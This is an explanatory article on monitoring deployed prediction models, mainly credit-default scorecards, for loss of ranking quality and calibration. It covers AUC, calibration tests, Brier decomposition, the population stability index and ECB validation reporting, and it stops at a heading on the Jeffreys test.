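# Monitoring deployed models for loss of calibration and loss of ranking quality

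## Ranking, calibration and why they fail separately

Banks, hospitals and many other organisations use prediction models to estimate probabilities from what they know about a case, such as the probability that a borrower will stop repaying or that a patient has cancer. Monitoring means comparing these estimates with the outcomes, once they are known, for as long as the model is in use. The deployer is the organisation that uses a model, whether or not it built the model.

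Ranking quality and calibration are the two most important properties. Ranking quality, which statisticians call discrimination, is how well the model's predictions place cases that have the event above cases that do not. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 5% of the cases given a 5% prediction should have the event. Credit-risk modellers usually add stability, which *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) defines as the similarity between the population used to build the model and the population to which it is now applied. A model can maintain its ranking quality while every probability is wrong, or keep its average prediction exactly right while it stops distinguishing cases that have the event from those that do not.

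### A lender with three bands of borrowers

A score is any number that puts cases in order. The outcome is what the deployer later observes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A cut-off is the score at which the deployer's treatment of a case changes, for instance from approving a loan to declining it. In lending, the score is often a probability of default (PD), the predicted chance that a borrower defaults within a set period, usually a year. Many credit scores give safer borrowers higher numbers, but here a higher score always means more risk.

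Suppose a lender has 3,000 borrowers in three bands of 1,000, and its model predicts default probabilities of 1%, 4% and 10% for the bands. In the first year the bands have 10, 40 and 100 defaults, as predicted.

The second year could go two ways, with the same model and again 1,000 borrowers in each band. In the *doubled year*, 20, 80 and 200 borrowers default, a total of 300 where the model predicted 150. In the *flat year*, 50 default in each band. The total matches the predicted 150, but the bands no longer separate riskier borrowers from safer ones.

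### Measuring the order

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. Year one has 150 defaulters and 2,850 non-defaulters, which makes 427,500 pairs. The defaulter is in the higher band in 234,600 pairs, and both are in the same band in 138,300. AUC is therefore (234,600 + 69,150) / 427,500, or 0.711. A perfect ranking would give 1, and guessing would give 0.5.

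Banks tend to report the Gini coefficient, or accuracy ratio, which is 2 × AUC − 1 and carries the same information on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1. The Gini coefficient is 0.421 in year one. Banks also use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which the online credit-scoring textbook *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation* describes as the largest gap, over all possible cut-offs, between the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters on the risky side. The largest gap here is 0.351, at a cut-off just below the 10% band, which catches 66.7% of the defaulters and 31.6% of the non-defaulters.

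This arithmetic used only the order of the bands by risk, not the values 1%, 4% and 10%. If the lender passes every score through a strictly increasing function $g$, then $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$, and $g(a) = g(b)$ exactly when $a = b$. Each pair that counted 1, ½ or 0 before still counts the same, so AUC cannot change. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC on one set of patients was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves AUC at 0.91, although anyone following the model would now decide against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

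A strictly increasing recalibration does not change the ranking, because it keeps distinct scores distinct and in order. If the lender instead merges the two safer bands into one, the merge creates new ties and AUC in year one drops to 0.675.

AUC also does not depend on how common default is. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, derives it from the score distributions of defaulters and non-defaulters, and the relative size of the two groups does not affect the result. AUC does rise slightly in the doubled year, to 0.722, because doubling the default rate in every band also changes how non-defaulters are spread over the bands. The riskiest band now holds 29.6% of them, down from 31.6% in year one, while defaulters are still spread in the ratio 1:4:10. Anyone monitoring AUC would conclude that the model had slightly improved.

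### Measuring the probabilities

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes four increasingly strict levels of calibration. The least strict, calibration-in-the-large, requires the average prediction to match the overall observed rate. The model meets this requirement in the flat year but not in the doubled year (5% against 10%).

The next level uses the logit of a probability, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is the logarithm of its odds. To get the calibration intercept, an analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the logit of the predictions and holds the coefficient at 1, so that only a constant can move:

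$$\text{logit}(q) = a + \text{logit}(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prediction and $q$ is the rate that fits the outcomes. The ideal $a$ is 0, and a positive value means the predictions were too low. In the doubled year $a = 0.78$, which multiplies every borrower's predicted odds of default by about 2.2. To get the calibration slope, the analyst also estimates the coefficient on the log-odds of $p$ instead of fixing it at 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions were too extreme, too high for risky cases and too low for safe ones, while a slope above 1 means they were not extreme enough. The slope is about 1.05 in the doubled year, so the spread of the predictions is still about right. In the flat year it is 0, because the predictions have no relation to the outcomes.

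Some papers, such as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, report the intercept from the second regression, in which both the intercept and the coefficient are free. In the flat year that intercept is −2.94, which readers would usually take to mean heavy overprediction, although the average prediction is exactly right. With the coefficient held at 1, the intercept is 0. A deployer comparing intercepts across reports should first check which regression produced them.

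A model meets the third level if 10% of the cases with a prediction of 10% have the event, and likewise for every other prediction. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes this in one number. The analyst sorts cases into bins, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. For the doubled year the gaps are 1, 4 and 10 percentage points, so ECE is 0.050. For the flat year they are 4, 1 and 5, so ECE is 0.033. The result depends on the bins. With all 3,000 borrowers in a single bin, ECE in the flat year would be 0. ECE also doesn't show where a model overestimates and where it underestimates, which is why Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of observed against predicted rates. The fourth level, correct probabilities for every combination of inputs, is unattainable in practice.

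Grades with correct PDs are in the correct order, so Tasche suggests that checking the ranking is of secondary importance. But correct PDs may not separate borrowers who default from those who don't. After the flat year, for example, the lender could assign everyone a PD of 5%. The predictions would match the observed default rate perfectly, but AUC would be 0.5.

### The Brier score mixes the two

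The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It reflects both ranking and calibration in one number, but it also changes with how common the outcome is.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms, which *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split for binned predictions. In a bin with prediction $p_k$ and observed rate $q_k$, the average squared error is $(p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1 - q_k)$. Average this over bins holding shares $w_k$ of the cases, write $\bar{y}$ for the overall rate, and the score becomes

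$$\sum_k w_k (p_k - q_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (q_k - \bar{y})^2 \;+\; \bar{y}(1 - \bar{y})$$

The first term, reliability, is calibration error, so a small value is good despite the name. The second, resolution, measures how far the observed rates in the bins spread around the overall rate, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how common the event is.

| | Year one | Doubled year | Flat year |
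|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults by band | 10, 40, 100 | 20, 80, 200 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Average prediction, observed rate | 5%, 5% | 5%, 10% | 5%, 5% |
| AUC | 0.711 | 0.722 | 0.500 |
| Gini | 0.421 | 0.444 | 0 |
| KS | 0.351 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Calibration intercept (coefficient held at 1) | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.05 | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0014 |
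| Resolution | 0.0014 | 0.0056 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0475 | 0.0900 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.0461 | 0.0883 | 0.0489 |

In the flat year the model loses all of its ability to rank, and the Brier score rises by 0.0028. In the doubled year it rises by 0.0422, fifteen times as much. Nearly all of this larger rise comes from the uncertainty term, which the model does not affect, while the worse reliability and the better resolution roughly cancel.

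Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, makes the same point with a single case. If the true risk is 10% and the model predicts 20%, the expected Brier score worsens by 0.01. If the true risk itself rises from 10% to 20% and the model predicts it perfectly, the expected score worsens by 0.07. So a low Brier score does not prove good calibration, and Brier scores from periods with different event rates are hard to compare. Dividing the Brier score by the uncertainty term helps with that comparison. The scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus that ratio, is about 0.03 in year one, 0.02 in the doubled year and −0.03 in the flat year. A negative value means the lender would have scored better by predicting the overall rate for everybody.

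### Three kinds of drift and their repairs

*Input shift* is a change in the mix of cases while the risk of any given case stays the same. Suppose the lender's 3,000 borrowers are now split 200, 2,600 and 200 across the three bands, and borrowers in each band still default at the predicted rate. Every PD is still right, but AUC falls from 0.711 to 0.570 because most borrowers now share a band, which leaves little to rank. Retraining would not help, but the cut-off may need to change, because a team with time to review 1,000 risky borrowers will find only 200 above the old cut-off.

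*Base-rate shift* is a change in how common the outcome is, with the features of positive and of negative cases unchanged. AUC therefore does not change. By Bayes' rule, every borrower's odds of default change by the same factor. If the overall rate goes from 5% to 10%, that factor is 2.11, and the bands move to about 2.1%, 8.1% and 19.0%, close to what happened in the doubled year. A new intercept corrects for this shift. In the doubled year, the intercept of 0.78 changes the model's PDs to 2.2%, 8.3% and 19.5%, and ECE falls from 0.050 to 0.003. Banks can also treat ranking and calibration separately from the start. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) describes a way of calibrating scores that estimates their ranking power and the overall default rate separately.

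*Relationship drift* is a change in how inputs relate to the outcome. A base-rate shift also changes the risk for given inputs, but it multiplies all the odds by the same factor, whereas in relationship drift the change differs from case to case. The flat year is an extreme example. A new intercept does not help there, because the intercept was already 0. Relationship drift usually harms both AUC and band-by-band calibration, and the repair is retraining. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case of two dementia models that underestimated risk for low-risk people and overestimated it for high-risk people, even after researchers refitted the intercept. The explanation was that the models came from a younger group, and body mass index and cholesterol relate to dementia differently at different ages.

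Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves the first two patterns and proposes a rule for when to expect each. Prognosis predicts a later effect from its causes, as when a doctor predicts heart attacks from age and cholesterol. A change in the mix of patients is then an input shift, so calibration should hold while AUC moves. Diagnosis infers a cause from its effects, so AUC should hold while calibration moves. The proof that calibration holds assumes that the model gave the right probabilities for every kind of case to begin with, and that the old data already contained every kind of case in the new data.

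The empirical evidence is weaker than the theoretical support. In data from a review of cardiovascular models, relative changes in AUC between the original study and later validations varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and the review had no usable calibration figures. Van Amsterdam also warns that calibration can fail when something outside the model's inputs shifts. For example, default prediction resembles prognosis, so under the rule its calibration should hold when the mix of borrowers changes, but a recession raises the risk of people whose application forms look the same as last year's.

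*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of checks that a deployer could use to tell a base-rate shift from relationship drift in credit models. One check is to shift the intercept until the average prediction matches the observed rate and see how much calibration error remains. If most of it disappears, the paper advises trying recalibration before any retraining. Another is to train a fresh model on recent cases and compare its AUC with the old model's on the same held-out recent cases. A large gap means there is a new relationship to learn. In the flat year, this second check would show whether some other input still distinguishes good borrowers from bad, in which case retraining would help, or whether none does, in which case a new model would do no better than the old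 one. AUC alone can miss relationship drift, because one input can stop predicting the outcome while others carry the same information. Shoeibi and colleagues present the step from diagnosis to action as conceptual guidance, which they did not test.

Researchers disagree to some extent about how quickly to recalibrate. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) recommend considering an update whenever validation shows poor calibration, starting with the intercept. Swaminathan and colleagues quote that advice as an example of what they call reflexive recalibration, and argue that the deployer should find the cause first. Their example is a cancer model that works at hospital A but looks miscalibrated at hospital B because the two hospitals grade tissue samples differently. If hospital B is about to adopt hospital A's grading, a model recalibrated on hospital B's past data will be miscalibrated from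 the day of the switch. They concede that finding causes takes expertise and data that a deployer may not have. Their position seems stronger for a deployer that can find out what changed, because a new intercept fits equally well whether the change was in record-keeping or in risk.

### Which decisions need order and which need probabilities

If the lender can call only 100 borrowers and wants the riskiest, it needs just the ranking. Suppose it calls 100 people from the top band each year. About 10 of them would have defaulted in year one and about 20 in the doubled year, but calling the top band is still the best available choice in both. In the flat year about 5 would have defaulted, no more than if the lender had chosen borrowers at random. Emergency room triage is similar, and van Amsterdam contrasts it with managing cardiovascular risk, where a model's value depends on calibration.

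A lender needs the probabilities themselves to set prices and reserves. In the doubled year, it has set money aside for 150 defaults and gets 300. Suppose it loses the whole loan on each default and has no other costs. To break even on the top band, it would charge 11.1% interest at the predicted PD of 10%, but it needs 25% at the true rate of 20%. In the flat year, total reserves are exactly right, but borrowers in the safest band pay about 1% interest when the break-even rate is 5.3%, and those in the riskiest band pay twice what they should.

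A decision based on a fixed probability cut-off depends on calibration as well as ranking. In the doubled year, a lender that declines everyone with a PD above 6% would keep lending to the middle band, which now defaults at 8%. It could avoid this by declining the riskiest third of applicants, whatever their PDs, but it would then have no control over how much risk it accepts. The 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues gives a medical example with two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

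The choice of threshold reflects how many unnecessary interventions the deployer will accept for each necessary one. Acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine. If the true risks are twice the predicted ones, a predicted risk of 10% is a true risk of 20%, and the deployer is accepting only up to four.

### Outcomes that arrive late, or only for some cases

All of these measures need outcomes, and the outcomes for a one-year PD take a year to arrive. A lender that misprices loans in January may not find out until the following January, after twelve more months of lending on the same model. Even then, there may be too few defaults for a reliable check. The 2019 article mentions a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, but the three-band lender has only 150 defaults in a normal year. Checks that use only the scores can be run immediately,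 but the best known, the population stability index, would be zero in both the doubled and the flat year because every band still holds 1,000 borrowers.

Counting only loans with a final result can also make recent lending look worse than it is, because a default can end a loan early while a good borrower may take years to repay. Early repayments have the opposite effect. An analyst cannot tell how much of an apparent rise in defaults is real without knowing each loan's term and the date of the snapshot, as Shoeibi and colleagues found.

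Other outcomes are never observed, such as defaults on loans a lender didn't grant. If the lender declines everyone in the top risk band, the year-one AUC among the borrowers it accepts is 0.654 instead of 0.711, even though nothing is wrong with the model. If the true risk of that band later fell from 10% to 5%, as in the flat year, the lender would have no record of it and would keep turning away customers who are no riskier than the rest. It can observe some of the missing outcomes by approving a few applicants it would normally decline, but it loses whatever they fail to repay.

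Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outlook, and those patients then do badly, the prediction turns out to be correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, and show that a model can have good discrimination or good calibration after deployment while making patients worse off.

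## Retail credit scorecards and the population stability index

A credit scorecard gives a borrower points for characteristics such as income or the number of recent credit applications, and adds them up. It is usually a logistic regression in a form that loan officers can read. Retail lenders use scorecards to approve applications, set prices and decide which late payers to call. To monitor a scorecard, a lender compares current applicants with the people whose data it used to build the model, which it can do on the day they apply. Once the loans are old enough, it also compares its predictions with actual defaults.

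### Early reports and late reports

An application scorecard usually has an outcome window of 12 to 18 months, according to Fair4All Finance's *RM09 Model Monitoring Policy* (2024), a guide for small British lenders such as credit unions. The early reports exist because of this wait, and they need only scores and inputs. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues, 2023) describes them as a way to validate a scorecard "to some extent" before outcomes are available.

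The population stability report compares the share of applicants in each score band with the share in the development sample, the data used to build the scorecard. Characteristic analysis makes the same comparison for each input. *Monitoring your new account acquisition decisions* (Michel, 2009), an article for the credit bureau Experian, lists marketing, pricing, competition and the economy among the reasons an applicant pool changes. Characteristic analysis helps the lender identify which inputs account for a change. It is also useful when nothing seems to have changed, because one characteristic may lower predicted probabilities of default while another raises them, leaving the average the same.

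Applicants' data can change even when their credit risk doesn't. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a hypothetical scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in the last two months as a sign of high risk. A new lender then enters the market and checks everybody's credit for a marketing campaign, which adds an enquiry to every file. Predicted PDs rise although actual risk is unchanged. A stability report would detect the change but not show what kind it was, so somebody has to look for the cause.

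After about a year, the lender can produce the reports that depend on loan outcomes. Fair4All Finance plots the Gini coefficient for each month's loans, with a warning line 10% (relative) below its value when the scorecard was developed. A second chart compares actual and predicted default rates, with warning lines 10% above and below the prediction. A third shows the default rate in each score band over time. If the lines for neighbouring bands start to cross, especially near the approval cut-off, the scorecard is losing its ability to rank borrowers.

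A fixed 10% margin causes many false alarms in a small portfolio. The lender with three bands of 1,000 borrowers expects 150 defaults. If defaults are independent, the number would fall below 135 or above 165 by chance in about one year in five. The guide also suggests thresholds based on a confidence interval, which is wider when there are fewer loans. For this lender, a 90% interval would run from about 131 to 169 defaults.

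### Calculating the index

The population stability index (PSI) summarizes the early comparison in one number. If $q_i$ is the share of the development sample in band $i$ and $p_i$ is the current share, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the development sample had 30% of borrowers in the low-risk band, 40% in the middle and 30% in the high-risk band, and the current shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. The low-risk band contributes (0.20 − 0.30) × ln(0.20/0.30) = 0.0405, the middle band contributes nothing, and the high-risk band contributes (0.40 − 0.30) × ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.0288. The PSI is the sum, 0.069. Lenders also apply the formula to the categories of a single input and call the result the characteristic stability index.

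Changes in different bands can't cancel out, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign and so no band contributes a negative amount. However, PSI doesn't show the direction of a shift. If the shares had moved to 40%, 40% and 20% instead, PSI would still be 0.069. With PDs of 1%, 4% and 10% for the three bands, the original shift would raise the average PD from 4.9% to 5.8%, while this one would lower it to 4.0%.

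The population stability index (PSI) also depends on how scores are divided into bands. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (Du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example with ten bands that each held 10% of borrowers at development and now alternate between 5% and 15%. The PSI is 0.275. Merging neighbouring bands in pairs leaves five bands of 20%, the same as at development, and the PSI drops to 0. If a band becomes empty, the PSI is infinite.

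### Where 0.10 and 0.25 came from

Most lenders read PSI against two cut-offs, 0.10 and 0.25. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both the cut-offs and the name of the index to E. M. Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. In an example in Lewis's book, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. Lewis did not derive the cut-offs from a defined size of shift or from sampling error. Textbooks repeated them, and Fair4All Finance still uses them as its amber and red lines, though it calls them a rule of thumb. In the doctoral dissertation *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that lenders apply the cut-offs without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

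The rate of false alarms depends on the number of borrowers. When $p$ and $q$ are close, $\ln(p/q)$ is approximately $(p-q)/q$, so each band contributes about $(p-q)^2/q$. Even if nothing has changed, two random samples of sizes $N$ and $M$ will have slightly different shares, and the expected squared difference is $q(1-q)(1/N + 1/M)$. Dividing by $q$ and adding up over $B$ bands gives

$$E[\text{PSI}] \approx (B-1)\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

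If the population has not changed, PSI divided by $(1/N + 1/M)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, where $N$ and $M$ are the two sample sizes and $B$ is the number of score bands. With ten bands, a very large development sample and 100 current borrowers, the expected PSI is therefore about 0.09, and about a third of such samples would exceed 0.10.

Potgieter and colleagues tested the upper cut-off of 0.25 by simulating a million samples at each of several sample sizes. With ten bands and no change in the population, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples of 50 borrowers, 0.9% of samples of 100, and almost none of 200. Du Pisanie and Visagie found that with 1,000 or more borrowers, PSI never reached even 0.10 in a million runs.

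Both papers also criticise the cut-offs as too lenient in large portfolios, but this criticism is less convincing. Potgieter and colleagues show that when the true shift is 0.10, a sample of 500 borrowers almost never gives a PSI of 0.25. A cut-off of 0.25 should behave that way unless a shift of 0.10 is serious enough to justify rebuilding the scorecard, which the simulation doesn't test. The lack of false alarms in large samples isn't a fault either. The main weakness of the cut-offs is that nobody has established how much worse the predictions are at a PSI of 0.10 or 0.25.

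One alternative is a significance test. Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo published critical values for PSI that depend on the sample sizes and the number of bands. With ten bands and 1,000 borrowers in each sample, the 5% critical value is about 0.034. With 100,000 in each, it is 0.00034, so the test will detect changes too small to matter to lenders. Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated a population of 100,000 in which one of ten bands fell from 10% to 9.5% of borrowers and another rose from 10% to 10.5%. A test at the 5% level that treated the development shares as known rejected stability in 99.99% of simulations. According to du Pisanie and colleagues, South African banks often score more than 10,000 applicants a month for a new product, and some rescore millions of existing customers.

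### Proposed replacements

Du Pisanie and Visagie propose that the lender decide in advance how large a change it can tolerate. They measure the largest relative change in any band, $\max_i |p_i - q_i|/q_i$, counting only the bands to which the lender offers the product. With a tolerance of 20%, a band that held 10% of borrowers may hold anything from 8% to 12%. The threshold for rejecting stability is higher in small samples, to allow for chance. With ten bands, six of them eligible for the product, the lender would reject stability if the measured change exceeded 43.0% for 1,000 borrowers, or 22.3% for 100,000. In the later review, du Pisanie and colleagues point out that very small bands can easily exceed the tolerance, because a few extra borrowers are a large relative change.

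The review adds two measures that do not depend on sample size. One is an effect size, which divides the change in each band by $\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)}$ and takes an average weighted by $q_i$. The other is the overlap, $\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$, the share of borrowers that the two distributions have in common. The overlap is probably the easiest measure to explain to a committee.

Potgieter and colleagues propose the population resemblance statistic (PRS), $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2/q_i$. It is almost equal to PSI for small shifts but has different cut-offs, which limit how often chance leads to the wrong action. The lender sets a tolerable change $\delta$ for each band and a multiple of $\delta$ that would be unacceptable. In a portfolio of 50 borrowers with five bands, counts of 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14 instead of 10 each gave a PSI of 0.310, which is red under Lewis's rule but only amber under PRS. In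 a portfolio of 10,000 with twenty bands, PRS gave a red result at a PSI of 0.0045.

That second result is hard to defend as a reason to rebuild a model. The recommended formula for $\delta$ makes the tolerable change a fixed fraction of the standard error, so the tolerance shrinks as the portfolio grows. In the portfolio of 10,000, the unacceptable change was about 31 borrowers in a band of 500. With ten bands, the red cut-off for PRS is always about 24.4 divided by the sample size, compared with 21.7 divided by the sample size for an ordinary chi-square test at the 1% level. With these settings, PRS is close to a slightly stricter significance test, and it too flags very small changes in large samples. A lender could avoid this by fixing the tolerance in percentage points, as du Pisanie and Visagie do in relative terms.

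The measures disagree about the earlier shift from 30/40/30 to 20/40/40.

| Measure | Value | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.069 | No action (below 0.10) |
| Largest relative change | 33% | Outside a tolerance of 20% |
| Weighted effect size | 0.131 | Practically significant (above 0.1) |
| Overlap | 90% | No published cut-off |
| PRS, 1,000 borrowers | 0.067 | Red, with the settings Potgieter and colleagues used |

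Taplin and Hunt (2019), in *The Population Accuracy Index*, instead propose an index that divides the average variance of the model's estimates for current cases by the same average at development. A shift counts against the model only if it moves cases to where the estimates are less precise. Values above 1.1 suggest a small change and values above 1.5 a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues object with a toy example in which an input had the values −2, 1 and 1 at development and now has 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The ranges don't overlap, yet the index is 0.86, which indicates no problem. This result is defensible because a regression line is most precise near the average of its original data, which was 0 here, and the new values are on the whole closer to 0 than the old ones. But this precision reflects only uncertainty in the fitted coefficients, on the assumption that the relationship between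 input and outcome still holds.

### Harmless and damaging drift

PSI can be large even when a scorecard still works well. In the earlier case of pure input shift, the three-band lender's borrowers went from 1,000 in each band to 200, 2,600 and 200, and every PD remained correct. The PSI for that shift is 1.37, more than five times the upper cut-off.

In the conference presentation *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, Forrest and Djurovic (2025) try to separate harmless drift from damaging drift. They start with 3,300 invented borrowers and a scorecard with two inputs, and ask how much the scorecard's coefficients would change if the lender refitted it after a shift. In the first shift, they increase one group of low-risk borrowers from 1,000 to 6,010 and leave the rest almost unchanged. PSI across the combinations of the two inputs is 0.75, but the largest change in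 any coefficient is about 0.02. In the second shift, the default rate rises from 5% to 33% in one group and falls from 20% to 6% in another. The main coefficient falls from 2.25 to 0.23, but PSI, which does not take default rates into account, is only 0.005.

Forrest and Djurovic use a matrix that converts small changes in the data into approximate changes in the refitted coefficients. Some movements of borrowers between groups barely affect the coefficients, so this part of the drift is harmless. Others change them a lot. For early warning, when defaults are not yet known, they consider only movements of population and find the combination that would change the model most. This gives a weight for each group. The lender multiplies each weight by the change in that group's size and adds up the results. Forrest and Djurovic call this a model risk scorecard. In their example, almost the whole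 score comes from 21 extra borrowers in a group that used to have 100.

If only the population changes, refitting a scorecard should give about the same coefficients, provided the scorecard has the right form and each group's risk stays the same. The example scorecard leaves out a strong interaction between its two inputs, so its coefficients are a compromise between groups, and the compromise depends on how many borrowers each group has. The early-warning score therefore identifies shifts that would expose weaknesses already present in the model. For a more evenly spread dataset, Forrest and Djurovic calculate that PSI tracks the change in the model to within about 4%, so a lender could work out during development whether PSI is good enough for its scorecard. The calculations are approximations for small shifts, and the examples are invented, so we don't yet know how well the weights would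 work on a real portfolio.

None of these measures detects a change in default rates within bands if each band's share of borrowers stays the same. In the year with doubled default rates, every logarithm in the formula is $\ln 1 = 0$, so PSI is 0. The characteristic index is also 0 if the mix of inputs hasn't changed. Du Pisanie and Visagie say that their test does not cover this case, giving an economic downturn as an example, and leave its detection to other measures. A low PSI is therefore weak evidence that a scorecard is still calibrated.

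### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

A newer group of methods estimates accuracy or AUC directly, from the model's own probabilities. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 10% chance of default, about 100 of them should default, and the lender can count those expected defaults before any have happened. NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software, calls its version confidence-based performance estimation. For a cut-off $t$, *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which applies the method to objects whose true class is unknown, gives the expected counts as

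$$\widehat{TP}=\sum_{p\ge t}p,\quad \widehat{FP}=\sum_{p\ge t}(1-p),\quad \widehat{FN}=\sum_{p<t}p,\quad \widehat{TN}=\sum_{p<t}(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is each borrower's PD, and the four counts are true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. If the three-band lender declines everyone with a PD above 6%, it expects to turn away 100 future defaulters and 900 good borrowers, and to accept 50 future defaulters and 1,950 good borrowers. Repeating the calculation for every cut-off gives an estimate of AUC.

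Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that if a model is calibrated, the simplest estimator of this type, its average confidence on a sample, is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy and gets closer to the true value as the sample grows. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer being correct. In a calibrated model, a share $s$ of the answers with confidence $s$ are correct, so averaging the confidence over all the answers gives the overall accuracy. Their method also gives a confidence interval for each batch by treating each answer as a coin toss with its own probability of success.

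In a simulation, Kivimäki and colleagues gradually replaced cases on which a model was 89.7% accurate with cases on which it was 83.8% accurate. They estimated accuracy from the model's average confidence, which followed the decline without systematic error in batches of 100 and 500. But the simulation drew each outcome from the confidence score, which guaranteed calibration. In separate experiments with trained models, the error of these estimates often rose in proportion to the calibration error.

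This makes the method circular for a lender worried about calibration. The predictions in both the doubled year and the flat year are the same as in year one, so the estimates are still 150 defaults and an AUC of 0.711. In fact, the doubled year has 300 defaults and the flat year has an AUC of 0.500. When the mix of borrowers changes to 200, 2,600 and 200 and the PDs stay correct, the method gives the lender the correct AUC, 0.570, a year early. PSI would only have shown that the population had changed a great deal.

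Even a pure input shift can break calibration if the model omits a relevant variable. Suppose half the borrowers with a PD of 10% are young and default at 14%, and the other half are older and default at 6%. The PD is right on average. If the young share rises to 80%, the group's default rate becomes 12.4%, although no individual borrower has become riskier. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called PAPE. It gives more weight to past cases that resemble the current ones, uses their known outcomes to recalibrate the scores, and then estimates performance. In this example, the past data already contain both default rates, so PAPE can recover the 12.4% if age is recorded.

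Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on more than 900 combinations of datasets and models, but its conditions are strict. NannyML requires that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed, that there is enough data, and that new cases fall within the range of the old ones. The year in which risk doubled for the same inputs violates the first condition, and a lender entering a new market violates the last. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that relying only on a model's own outputs amplifies its biases once the data shifts, and they add a second, general-purpose model as a reference. The second model could reveal errors specific to the first, but if both were trained before a recession, both may underestimate the risk.

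Using a few real outcomes removes some of the circularity. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tests a method that estimates calibration error, accuracy and AUC from 20, 50 or 100 cases with known outcomes and 1,000 without. In its main experiments, both groups come from the same population. A lender's first known outcomes would not meet this condition, because loans that have already defaulted are not a random sample of recent loans.

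A lender can more easily shorten the outcome window for all borrowers. Fair4All Finance suggests counting borrowers who fall two payments behind within six months, as a substitute for default within twelve. Suppose 3% of borrowers normally fall that far behind, but 6% of this year's borrowers have, while the share of borrowers in each score band is unchanged. PSI would still be 0, and an estimate based on the model's own PDs would still be 150 defaults. The early arrears would reveal the problem six months before the full default figures, but the lender would need to check that missed payments still lead to default as often as they used to.

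## The European Central Bank's yearly tests of bank default models

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. With its permission, a bank can use its own models to calculate the capital it must hold against loan losses. If a model's estimated probability of default (PD) is too low, the bank holds too little capital and underprices its loans. Each year, banks with this permission run a common set of tests on every approved credit-risk model and send the results to the ECB. They test PD models separately for calibration (which the ECB calls "predictive ability"), ranking quality ("discriminatory power") and stability.

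### What a bank files

The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) define the tests. This February 2019 version appears to be the latest. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) explain how to upload the results, which banks must still do for every approved model.

Each test compares customers' grades and PDs at the start of a one-year period with their defaults during that year. A grade is a band of customers who share a PD. The bank leaves out customers whose ratings were more than 12 months old at the start, or relied on financial statements more than 24 months old. It reports how many it left out and how many of them defaulted, so the ECB can judge whether the exclusions make the model look better than it is. It also reports how often staff overrode the model's rating.

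### Predictive ability: the Jeffreys test

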